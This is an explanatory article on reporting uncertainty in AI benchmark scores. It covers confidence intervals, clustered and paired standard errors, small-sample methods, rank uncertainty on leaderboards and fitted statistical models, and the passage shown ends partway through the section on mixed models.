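# Reporting uncertainty in AI evaluation results: confidence intervals, raw data and track records

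## What an evaluation score leaves out

An AI evaluation tests an AI system under stated conditions and scores it by a stated rule. Developers use evaluations to compare a new model with older ones, companies consult them before deploying a system, and regulators use them to assess risk. Most evaluations of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks given to many systems. One run can produce thousands of results, but the public usually sees only a single percentage for each model, often to one decimal place and with no indication of how much it might change if someone repeated the test.

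### From items to an average

Most AI evaluations follow the same steps, which Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) describe in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in the journal Science. A benchmark is a set of items, each a single question or task. The model attempts each item, and one attempt is a trial. Language models generate text partly by chance, so the same model can succeed on one trial of an item and fail on the next. A scoring rule then turns each response into a number, commonly 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The usual rule is an exact match with a reference answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least some items, and 17.1% used another language model as judge for at least part of the scoring.

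SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a widely used test of programming ability whose 500 items are real issues from software repositories. The harness, the software that puts items to a model and scores its answers, fetches the repository, gives the model the issue, applies the change the model proposes and runs the repository's tests. An evaluator who runs ten trials per issue gets a table of 500 rows and 10 columns, or 5,000 ones and zeros. Each cell has a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did during that trial. The published score is the mean of the cells. The item-level results are the items, the responses and the scores before averaging.

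A mean score hides differences between items and differences between trials on the same item. Buran and Čadek criticize both losses in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the first with a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. The same system would have scored far higher on a test with only light-skinned faces. Averaging also requires a choice of weights, which evaluators seldom defend. The leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, gives a task about sports the same weight as a task about causal reasoning.

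### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

Even for a reader who wants only the average, the printed figure is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats an evaluation as an experiment in which the questions are a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, due to sampling. For right-or-wrong scores with one trial per item, Miller's formula is

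standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed share of correct answers and n the number of items. A model that solves 70% of 1,000 items has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), about 1.4 percentage points. Because n stands under a square root, an evaluator who wants to halve the standard error needs four times as many items.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 67.2% to 72.8%. The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages of many independent results tend to follow. This approximation is poor when there are few items, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against it for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

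The "95%" describes the procedure used to calculate the interval. If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times, with new items and a new interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value, provided that the formula's assumptions held. A common mistake is to apply the figure to one published interval, as in "there is a 95% chance that the true score lies between 67.2% and 72.8%". That sentence describes a Bayesian credible interval, which requires a statistical model and a prior, an assumption about which values were plausible before the data came in. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, regards the distinction as largely irrelevant to practical decisions, since the two kinds of interval typically converge on large datasets. That seems right for a benchmark with thousands of items. A more serious mistake is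 to read the 95% as confidence in the claim as a whole, such as that the model is good at mathematics, because the calculation doesn't account for a faulty answer key or a badly chosen set of questions.

Statisticians judge a method for computing intervals by its coverage, the share of its intervals that contain the true value. If a method's 95% confidence intervals contain the true value only 80% of the time, they are too narrow, and their users will see differences between models where none exist. Nobody knows the true value in a real evaluation, so researchers check coverage by simulation. They fix a true value, generate thousands of artificial evaluations from it and count how many of the resulting intervals contain it.

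The confidence interval for a score depends on which true value the score is meant to estimate. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes two possibilities. Benchmark accuracy is the score a model would average over endless trials on the benchmark's own items. Generalized accuracy is the score it would average over the wider population of similar items. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for chance in which items were included in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without enough evidence to conclude that they differ in generalized accuracy.

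Researchers who compile a systematic review in medicine or science must sort large numbers of abstracts into relevant and irrelevant, and some now test language models on this task. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for such tests, points out that an evaluator who has the model's label and the correct label for every abstract in a review has data on the complete population. Sampling error is therefore meaningless for a claim about that review, though it matters for a claim about the next one, so readers can't interpret a confidence interval unless its author names the population.

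Most people who quote a benchmark score want to know whether the model can do mathematics in general, not how it does on one list of problems. Miller's framework allows that wider claim by assuming that the questions were drawn at random, but few benchmarks are built that way. Bean and colleagues found random sampling in 17.1% of their papers, and as the only method in 7.0%. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that was readily available. When questions are not drawn at random, a confidence interval applies to other questions only to the extent that they resemble the ones tested. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Those questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so the score would not predict performance on similar problems with larger numbers.

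Miller splits the variance of a score (its standard error squared) into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the model's answers. Running more trials per question shrinks only the second part. In his example, where the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, two trials per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds.

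### Two models with the same average

Consider a benchmark of 100 items on which two models get four trials per item. Model A has a 50% chance of success on every item, every time. Model B always solves half of the items and never solves the rest. Both average 50%, although A's observed score will wander a little around that figure. Sorted by the number of successful trials, their items look quite different:

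| Successful trials, out of four | Model A: expected number of items | Model B: number of items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 38 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 50 |

Model A has a 50% chance of solving each item on any attempt, so it should get all four trials right on about 6% of the items (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in sixteen). Model B does so on 50%, because it solves the same half of the items every time. A user who can automatically check answers and try again would still prefer A, which should solve about 94 of the 100 items at least once in four attempts, while B will never solve more than 50. B is better for a user who needs the same result every time, though that user would want to know which half it can solve.

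The average alone gives a reader no reason to prefer either model. An interval shows how far each 50% might move with a different set of items. If the evaluator first averages the four trials on each item, B's interval is about twice as wide as A's, but a reader is unlikely to know how to infer the difference between the models from that. With a single trial per item, the intervals no longer differ in this way.

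A reader can settle the matter by looking at the full table, where B's rows are all ones or all zeros, and can then check whether B's failures share a subject or format. But about six of A's rows will show four straight successes by luck, and a reader looking for A's strengths might mistake these for real abilities.

An evaluator's record of past reports helps a reader judge whether to believe the table, though it doesn't show the pattern of results within either model. If outsiders who repeated this evaluator's earlier tests kept getting scores ten points lower, both 50% figures would look doubtful. Neither the interval nor the rows of ones and zeros would have given the reader reason to doubt them.

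Real systems fall between A and B. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents (language models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps) ten times each on all 500 items of SWE-bench Verified. One agent, built on the open model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of items on an average attempt. From the ten runs, they estimated that it would solve 52.9% of items at least once in five attempts and 15.5% on all five. An agent like A, with a 34.4% chance on every item, would solve only about 0.5% of items on all five attempts, and an agent like B would solve 34.4%, so a reader cannot tell from the average alone how consistently an agent solves the same items.

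NIST found a similar contrast between two sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult language tasks. The models it tested averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, as with model B, results varied less between trials of the same question and more between questions than they did on the logic problems. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a Princeton group's response to a separate NIST draft on evaluation practice, treats accuracy as necessary but insufficient and makes consistency a separate objective. It draws on over 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models.

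### What makes a score vary, and how often anyone reports it

Model A's average varies only because its answers are random, but published scores vary for several reasons. One is the choice of items. A two-point gap between models on a few thousand items is often within the noise from sample size alone, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations. Another is the model's own randomness. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the lowest and highest of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. A spread remained when they set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, to zero. Scores also depend on the prompt and the harness, including the wording of the question, the policy on retries and the code that extracts an answer from the response. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent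 Benchmarks* (2026) counts all of these among the conditions of a reproducible result. The grader is another source of variation, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* stresses that this is a particular worry when a language model does the grading.

Few authors report any of this variation. The best count comes from Bean and colleagues, who began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Keywords and an automatic screen reduced these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Of those, 16.0%, about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure is approximate. One reviewer coded most of the papers, and in a sample of 46 coded by two reviewers, agreement across all questions was moderate (a mean kappa of 0.524, where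 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Even so, coding errors would have to be enormous to turn 16% into a majority. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Researchers who test agents can point to cost as a reason for not reporting uncertainty, since each trial may take many steps and many paid calls to a model. *FlyAOC* (2026), itself an agent benchmark, lists five influential predecessors that reported results without formal confidence intervals or significance tests: SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, most researchers run an agent only once per task. *evalci* traces the habit further back, citing a 2018 survey of language-processing papers, which found that researchers routinely ignored or misapplied significance testing. Companies may be changing their practice. Arawjo has noticed more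 error bars in developers' announcements, but most of them show one standard error to each side, about half the width of a 95% interval, and many are unlabeled.

Newer and larger surveys count other omissions, and neither of the two largest gives a new figure for error bars. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and grouped them by model, benchmark and scoring measure. Of these groups, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, most often the limit on response length or the temperature. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had nothing to compare it with. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) on the mathematics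 benchmark MATH-500 range from 84.7% to 98.9% depending on who reports them. That range is far wider than chance would produce on a test of some hundreds of items, so differences in set-up are the likelier cause.

Readers often lack even the date of the test. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Among those whose full text they could examine, 18.4% stated when the evaluation took place. Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often switch this reasoning on or off. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on such models disclosed which setting they used. As for item-level results, Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which 4% of papers at top AI venues reported their results in full. That figure predates most of the benchmarks discussed here.

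Proposals for better reporting fall into four groups. Evaluators could report an interval around every score. They could fit a statistical model that jointly estimates each AI system's ability and each item's difficulty, and report its estimates. They could release the item-level results so that readers can do their own analysis. Or readers could judge a score by its source's track record, meaning how well the source's earlier claims and forecasts held up when checked.

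## The case for an interval around every score

An interval is the easiest of the four to produce. An evaluator can calculate it from existing scores and print it in a few characters, without revealing any test items. If two laboratories that have not coordinated each publish a score with its standard error, a reader can test whether the gap is larger than chance would explain, even if the laboratories used different random subsets of the questions. Evan Miller of Anthropic made the fullest argument for the practice in 2024, and later authors, including his critics, have built on his formulas.

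### An evaluation as an experiment

Miller's framework treats an evaluation as an experiment on randomly sampled questions, whereas developers tend to treat it as a contest that the highest score wins. The experiment estimates the model's average score over the whole population of questions, an average nobody can observe. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, explains that this average matters because a conclusion about a model's skill should still hold if someone wrote a new test with the same spread of difficulty.

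The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) for the standard error applies only to right-or-wrong scores. Miller's general version is

standard error = √(s²/n)

where s² is the variance of the item scores, found by squaring each score's distance from the mean, adding up the squares and dividing by n − 1. The two versions agree when every score is 0 or 1. They can differ a great deal when a grader gives partial credit. If a model earned exactly half a point on each of 100 items, s² would be zero, but the right-or-wrong formula would give a standard error of 5 percentage points. Miller found a milder form of this mistake in Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, which used the right-or-wrong formula throughout and so printed some intervals that were too wide.

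Other intervals in the same report were probably too narrow, because many benchmarks contain questions in groups. A reading-comprehension test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will get several of them wrong together. Twelve such questions carry less information than twelve questions on separate passages. Miller borrows a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error:

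clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the mean score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions i and j from the same group. If a model does well on some passages and badly on others, the two factors in most of the products have the same sign, so the sum is positive and the standard error grows. If scores within a group are unrelated, the sum is near zero and the correction has little effect.

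The effect of clustering on the standard error varies a lot between benchmarks. Miller calculated the ordinary and clustered errors for three of them, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ordinary error was 0.44 points and the clustered one 1.34, so the test is about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in several languages, the error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. Evaluators can't know in advance how much clustering will matter, but the calculation takes a few lines of code, so there is little excuse for omitting it.

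### Repeated trials and the temperature setting

The savings from repeated trials given in the previous section, a third off the variance for two trials and half for four, come from a short calculation. Suppose a model's chance of success, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance of x between questions is then 1/12. On a question with chance x, a single trial has variance x(1 − x), which averages 1/6 over all questions. With K trials per question the variance of the score is

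(1/12 + 1/(6K))/n

which gives 1/4n for one trial, 1/6n for two and 1/8n for four. Miller advises adding trials until the second term is small beside the first and then stopping. Four times as many questions would have cut the variance to a quarter, for the same number of calls to the model, so repeated trials make most sense where good questions are hard to come by.

Evaluators who run several trials on each item should average the trials on each item first, then apply the formula to those averages. Counting every trial as a separate item can make the standard error too small. With 100 items and four trials on each, it would mean using n = 400 instead of n = 100. For model B in the earlier example, which always solves the same half of the items, that gives a standard error of 2.5 points. The correct figure is 5, because the second, third and fourth trials added no information.

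For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without first writing out its reasoning, a better method is to use the probability the model assigns to the correct letter as the score. The evaluator can do this because the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or symbol. This completely removes the randomness of the answers from the score.

Miller advises against trying to reduce the variance by setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick its most probable word. If the model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, temperature zero turns every chance above one half into certain success and every chance below it into certain failure. This removes the randomness within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single trial stays the same,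 and repeated trials can no longer reduce it. The score can also shift. If the chances run evenly from one third to 1, the average score is 67% at normal temperature and 75% at zero, though the model is the same.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. Most of the variation was between questions at 0.2 and between answers to the same question at 0.8, but the total hardly changed. Temperature can also have a large effect on an agent's score. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview with a minimal harness, it solved 31.4% of SWE-bench Verified at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, with the same spread between runs. A second model, Devstral-2, showed no significant change. An evaluator who lowers the temperature to reduce noise may therefore measure a different system from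 the one people use.

### Why overlapping intervals do not show a tie

Readers usually want to compare models, and the obvious way is to check whether their intervals overlap. Suppose model C answers 70% of 1,000 items correctly and model D answers 67%. Their 95% intervals run from 67.2% to 72.8% and from 64.1% to 69.9%. These overlap by almost three points, so many readers would call the result a tie.

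They would be using too strict a test. For two independent results, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_C² + SE_D²), which for equal errors is about 1.4 times either one. A difference is therefore significant at the usual 5% level once it exceeds about 2.8 standard errors of a single score. Two 95% intervals of equal width don't separate until the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart. Any difference between those two figures is significant although the intervals overlap. (The converse is safe: if two models' 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference between them is significant.)

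In this example the 3-point gap still falls short, because the interval for the difference runs from −1.1 to 7.1 and includes zero. But this calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same items. Suppose both were right on 590 items and both wrong on 220, while C alone was right on 110 and D alone on 80. On the 810 items where they agree, the difference in score is zero, however hard or easy the item was. The paired difference, which subtracts D's score from C's on each item and then averages the results, is still 3 points, but its standard error is only 1.4 points. The interval now runs from 0.3 to 5.7 and excludes zero, so C's lead is larger than chance would explain.

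The gain depends on how far two models find the same questions hard:

paired standard error = √(SE_C² + SE_D² − 2r × SE_C × SE_D)

where r is the correlation between their item scores, about 0.56 here. Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks. Miller calls the reduction "free", since it requires no further runs, and recommends that developers publish the difference, its interval and the correlation for each pair of models. His own illustration uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought wins on two benchmarks out of three, by about 3 points each time, and a reader counting wins would choose it. With paired intervals, only Galleon's lead of 2.5 points on the third benchmark is distinguishable from noise.

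Miller gave little data on how much these refinements matter in practice, but Wang, a researcher at Meta, has since supplied it from more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models that solve about half the questions must differ by 11 points before a separate interval for each model can establish a difference. Either pairing or averaging over repeated trials lowers that to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. On most benchmarks in the data, the paired standard error with one trial per question was close to the standard error of a single model's score, as in the example above, where both are 1.4 points. A reader who has only one model's standard error can therefore make a rough test by checking whether the gap between the two scores is more than twice that standard error.

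Wang also raises a problem with putting one error bar beside each model on a leaderboard. The error in a comparison depends on which two models are being compared. Two versions of the same model may succeed and fail on nearly the same items, so that a one-point gap between them is real, while the same gap between either version and a rival is noise. A single bar per model cannot show both facts. I would not call such bars useless, since the doubling rule works for most pairs, but they cannot replace paired intervals when two models are close.

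### How many items are enough

The same arithmetic, run backwards, tells an evaluator before the test whether it can detect the difference of interest. Miller's formula for the number of independent questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' chances of success. The σ² terms are the variances of the models' answers to a given question, and K is the number of trials for each model. The constant 1.96 keeps the rate of false alarms at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ. With ω² = 1/9 and no randomness in the answers, an evaluator needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

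Many evaluations have far fewer questions, and for them the formula gives the smallest detectable difference instead. With 198 questions, ω² = 1/9, and σ² = 1/6 for each model, the smallest gap the test can reliably detect is 13.2 points with one trial per question, 7.5 with ten, and about 6.6 with unlimited trials. A developer who announces a 3-point improvement on such a test is therefore claiming more than the test can usually show.

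Bjarnason and colleagues made a similar calculation for coding agents, with more encouraging results. At the typical spread between their runs, nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified, and 36 are enough to detect a 1-point improvement. Their calculation treats the 500 issues as fixed and covers only variation between runs, so it can show only that one agent is better on those issues, which is a narrower claim than Miller's.

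### When the benchmark is small

All of these intervals rest on the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem justifies for averages of many independent results. Bowyer and colleagues accept that evaluations should come with error bars, but object that the benchmarks that matter most no longer have many items, because expert questions are expensive. When they wrote in 2025, FrontierMath had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems, and MLE-bench had 75 machine-learning competitions. Even a large collection such as BIG-bench consists of smaller tasks that an evaluator may want to score separately.

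They used simulations to test how often the usual methods produce intervals that contain the true accuracy. For each experiment, they drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, then generated 200 artificial evaluations per accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Textbook 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often at smaller sizes. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the evaluator's own results, failed in much the same way.

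The shortfall of 2.5 points at 100 questions is an average over all accuracies. The textbook interval does worst near the ends of the scale, including the top, where strong models often score. For a model with a true accuracy of 95%, the interval's coverage at 100 questions, calculated from the binomial distribution, is only about 88%.

In the extreme case, a model answers all 30 questions on a test correctly. The observed share p is 1, so p(1 − p) and the standard error are both zero, and the textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%. Taken literally, this would mean that the model can never fail. Yet a model with a true accuracy of 95% would get a perfect score on 30 questions about one time in five, and a model with a true accuracy of 89% would do so about 3% of the time.

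The error comes from calculating the spread at the observed score. Edwin Wilson proposed a remedy in 1927: for every possible true accuracy θ, calculate the spread that θ itself would produce, and keep each θ for which the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the limits

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²))/(1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For a perfect score the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²), which is 30/33.84, or 88.6%.

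A Bayesian calculation gives nearly the same result. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After 30 successes and no failures, the updated distribution is Beta(31, 1), whose 2.5th percentile is 0.025^(1/31), or 88.8%. A third method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true accuracy but is wider than necessary on average.

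| Method | 95% interval for 30 correct out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Textbook (normal approximation) | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 88.6% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 88.4% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 88.8% to 99.9% |

For a single model and unrelated questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. Both take one or two lines of code with standard software, so there is little reason to use the textbook formula instead. Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual defence of that formula, that it is good enough when its assumptions hold, but they deliberately name no sample size at which it becomes safe.

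Their case for Bayesian methods is weaker in more complicated settings. With grouped questions, Miller's clustered intervals also had too little coverage on small samples, and only a Bayesian model with a term for the groups had the right coverage. Paired comparisons gave a similar result. But in these simulations the Bayesian method assumed the same process that generated the data, an advantage no evaluator has in practice. They also tested a uniform prior when true accuracies cluster around high or low values, but did not vary the model's structure as thoroughly. In that test, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on the smallest samples, but generally still did no worse than the textbook ones. For a small benchmark with grouped questions, an evaluator does best to treat any of these intervals as approximate.

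Once models solve a fair share of a benchmark's tasks, differences between their scores are subject to ordinary variation, even if the tasks are very hard. Some builders of agent benchmarks might object that small samples matter less on very hard tasks because nobody solves them by guessing. Wang accepts this for extreme cases, such as a model solving an important open problem, where one success would be enough.

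### Ranks and many comparisons

A leaderboard implies a comparison between every pair of models on it. Nine models make 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, testing each pair separately at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average. Statisticians therefore require stronger evidence when they make many comparisons. A common method, Holm's correction, starts with each pair's p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. It multiplies the smallest of the 36 p-values by 36, the next smallest by 35 and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, it is raised to match.

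*evalci* applies this to a table in Meta's Llama 3 report that compares nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points, were not significant after correction. The 0.8-point gap separated the top two models.

Tests like these also yield a confidence set for each model's rank. Its best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. In the terms of *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), some orderings are "resolved" and the rest "unresolved". Applied to the MMLU results, the rule gives:

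| Model | MMLU accuracy | Printed rank | Confidence set for rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.9% | 1 | 1–2 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% | 2 | 1–2 |
| Llama 3 405B | 87.3% | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4 (0125) | 85.1% | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.6% | 5 | 5–6 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 82.6% | 6 | 5–6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 76.9% | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.7% | 8 | 8–9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.4% | 9 | 8–9 |

Three in eight is an upper limit on the share of gaps that are not statistically significant. Meta had published only the averages, so the reanalysis had to reconstruct right and wrong answers at random and could not pair them by question. Each of the three gaps is between 2.2 and 2.4 unpaired standard errors wide, which is enough to pass a single test, and they fail only after the correction for 36 comparisons. If Wang's rule of thumb holds for these models, all eight gaps would probably have been significant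 in a paired test.

That would still not settle the ranking, because MMLU's questions come from 57 subjects and a model's lead may depend on which subjects the benchmark includes. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, examined 15 models on MMLU with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, each model had a distinct rank. When they treated the subjects as a sample from a wider range of subjects, the rank intervals overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. When they treated the prompts as the sample, the models were clearly separated again. The scores were identical in all three analyses, so a rank interval means little unless the report names the population that the data are meant to represent. They also tried ignoring differences of less than 2 points as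 too small to matter to users, and the rank intervals then overlapped in every analysis.

Even a well-chosen method can fail when models are tied, and ties and near-ties are where readers most need a warning. In simulations for a companion paper, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) found that bootstrap intervals for ranks contained the true rank 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% when some were. Intervals built from corrected pairwise tests stayed at 98% or above.

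Their basic intervals give a guarantee for each model's rank separately. A reader who picks the winner from the whole table needs a stronger guarantee, that all the rank sets are correct at once. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) derives such sets for rankings based on people's preferences between two answers. If the intervals for all the pairwise differences are correct together, every ordering that follows from them is correct too. These sets are wider than the basic intervals.

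Live leaderboards add a further problem because people check them while results are still arriving. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times during the evaluation. Methods designed for a single check, with a nominal error rate of 5%, produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs. An evaluator who stops as soon as one model appears to lead will often stop because of one of these errors.

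Their alternative works like a series of bets. For each pair of models, an imaginary gambler stakes part of a fund on one model outscoring the other on the next item. If that model is not better, the fund cannot be expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%. Reaching that level is therefore good evidence that the model is better, no matter when someone looks. The full method combines these bets across all possible orderings of the models. At a planned look halfway through an evaluation, it confirmed about as many differences as the best single-look method. It requires a fixed list of models and a random order of items, so a public leaderboard that adds a new model every week could not use it unchanged.

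### The intervals that reports print

Published intervals differ in what they cover, and their labels rarely make this clear. The Llama 3 report was an early exception to the habit of publishing scores without intervals, but its intervals don't account for groups of related questions or for pairing. Wang points out that they also add no information for a reader who knows the accuracy and the number of questions, because the formula uses only those two numbers. The report gives no intervals for scores that are not simple averages.

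Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between two answers, did much to popularize intervals. It bootstraps an interval around each model's Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess that rises with wins and falls with losses. Each score combines a model's results against all opponents, so its interval is a poor guide to how any two models compare. TabArena, a leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables of data, also reports intervals around Elo scores. According to Neuhof and Benjamini, however, it gives no uncertainty for the ranks, which are what most visitors come to see.

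The 2026 paper on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, reports confidence intervals that reflect only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks, of which there are fewer than 100. Wang considers this incorrect for a test meant to measure a general ability. An agent that always solved the same 50 tasks out of 100 would get an interval of zero width, although it could easily score 45 or 55 on a new set of 100 similar tasks. The intervals would be right for a claim about accuracy on those particular tasks, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy and distinguishes from generalized accuracy.

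One proposed standard, *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), would require evaluations of software-engineering systems to report a confidence interval and its confidence level for every primary result. Under the standard, evaluations should also report a measure of stability separately, such as the standard deviation between runs, so that readers know which of the two an error bar represents.

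## The case for a fitted statistical model

An unlabeled error bar leaves readers to guess which quantity the evaluator meant to estimate and under what assumptions. Some statisticians argue that evaluators should settle both points first by writing down a statistical model of how the results arise, then fit the model to the data and publish its estimates along with its assumptions. Two government bodies have developed this approach: NIST, in a February 2026 report (AI 800-3), and the UK AI Security Institute, in a software framework called HiBayES.

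### Two accuracies, two standard errors

The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of n items, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar items. If every item gets the same number of trials, the plain average score estimates both, but the standard errors differ.

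With the items fixed, only the randomness of the answers can move the average:

benchmark standard error = √(Σ vᵢ/K)/n

where vᵢ is the variance of the scores on item i and K is the number of trials per item. For generalized accuracy, the choice of items matters too, so the standard error is √(s²/n), with s² as the variance of the n item averages. The earlier example had 100 items and two models that both averaged 50%. Model A had an even chance on every item, and model B always solved the same half. Their expected standard errors, in percentage points, are:

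| Quantity and method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, four trials per item | 2.5 | 0 |
| Generalized accuracy, four trials per item | 2.5 | 5 |
| Simple formula, one trial per item | 5 | 5 |

A's first two errors match because every item is equally hard for A, so a new set of items would add no uncertainty. B's 50% is exact for these 100 items but could change with a new set.

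The simple formula divides the standard deviation of n single answers by √n. According to NIST, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The standard deviation includes differences between items, which cause no error when the items are fixed, so for B the formula gives 5 points when the correct value is 0. For A, whose items do not differ, the formula is correct for a single trial. An evaluator who wants the right interval for benchmark accuracy needs at least two trials per item, because a single failure could be either bad luck or a lasting inability.

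The choice between the two accuracies can change a conclusion. In an example from Wang, two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The second is certainly better on those questions. But Wang points out that each score would typically move by 5 points with another sample of questions, so the second model is not reliably better at questions of this kind. Wang would ignore this variation only when the specific questions matter, as in a driving-theory test with a published question list.

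### A mixed model for right-or-wrong answers

These formulas treat each language model separately. A mixed model describes all of them, and all the items, in one equation. If p is the chance that language model m answers item i correctly on a single trial, then

log(p/(1 − p)) = β + aₘ + bᵢ + cᵢₘ

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. It is 0 when p is 50%, 1 when p is about 73% and 2 when p is about 88%. It has no upper or lower limit, so no combination of terms on the right can produce a chance above 100%.

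On the right, β is the log-odds of a correct answer for an average language model on an average item, aₘ is the ability of model m relative to that average, and bᵢ is the easiness of item i. The last term, cᵢₘ, is an interaction that lets model m do better or worse on item i than its ability and the item's easiness would predict. Each trial is then like a coin toss that lands on "correct" with probability p.

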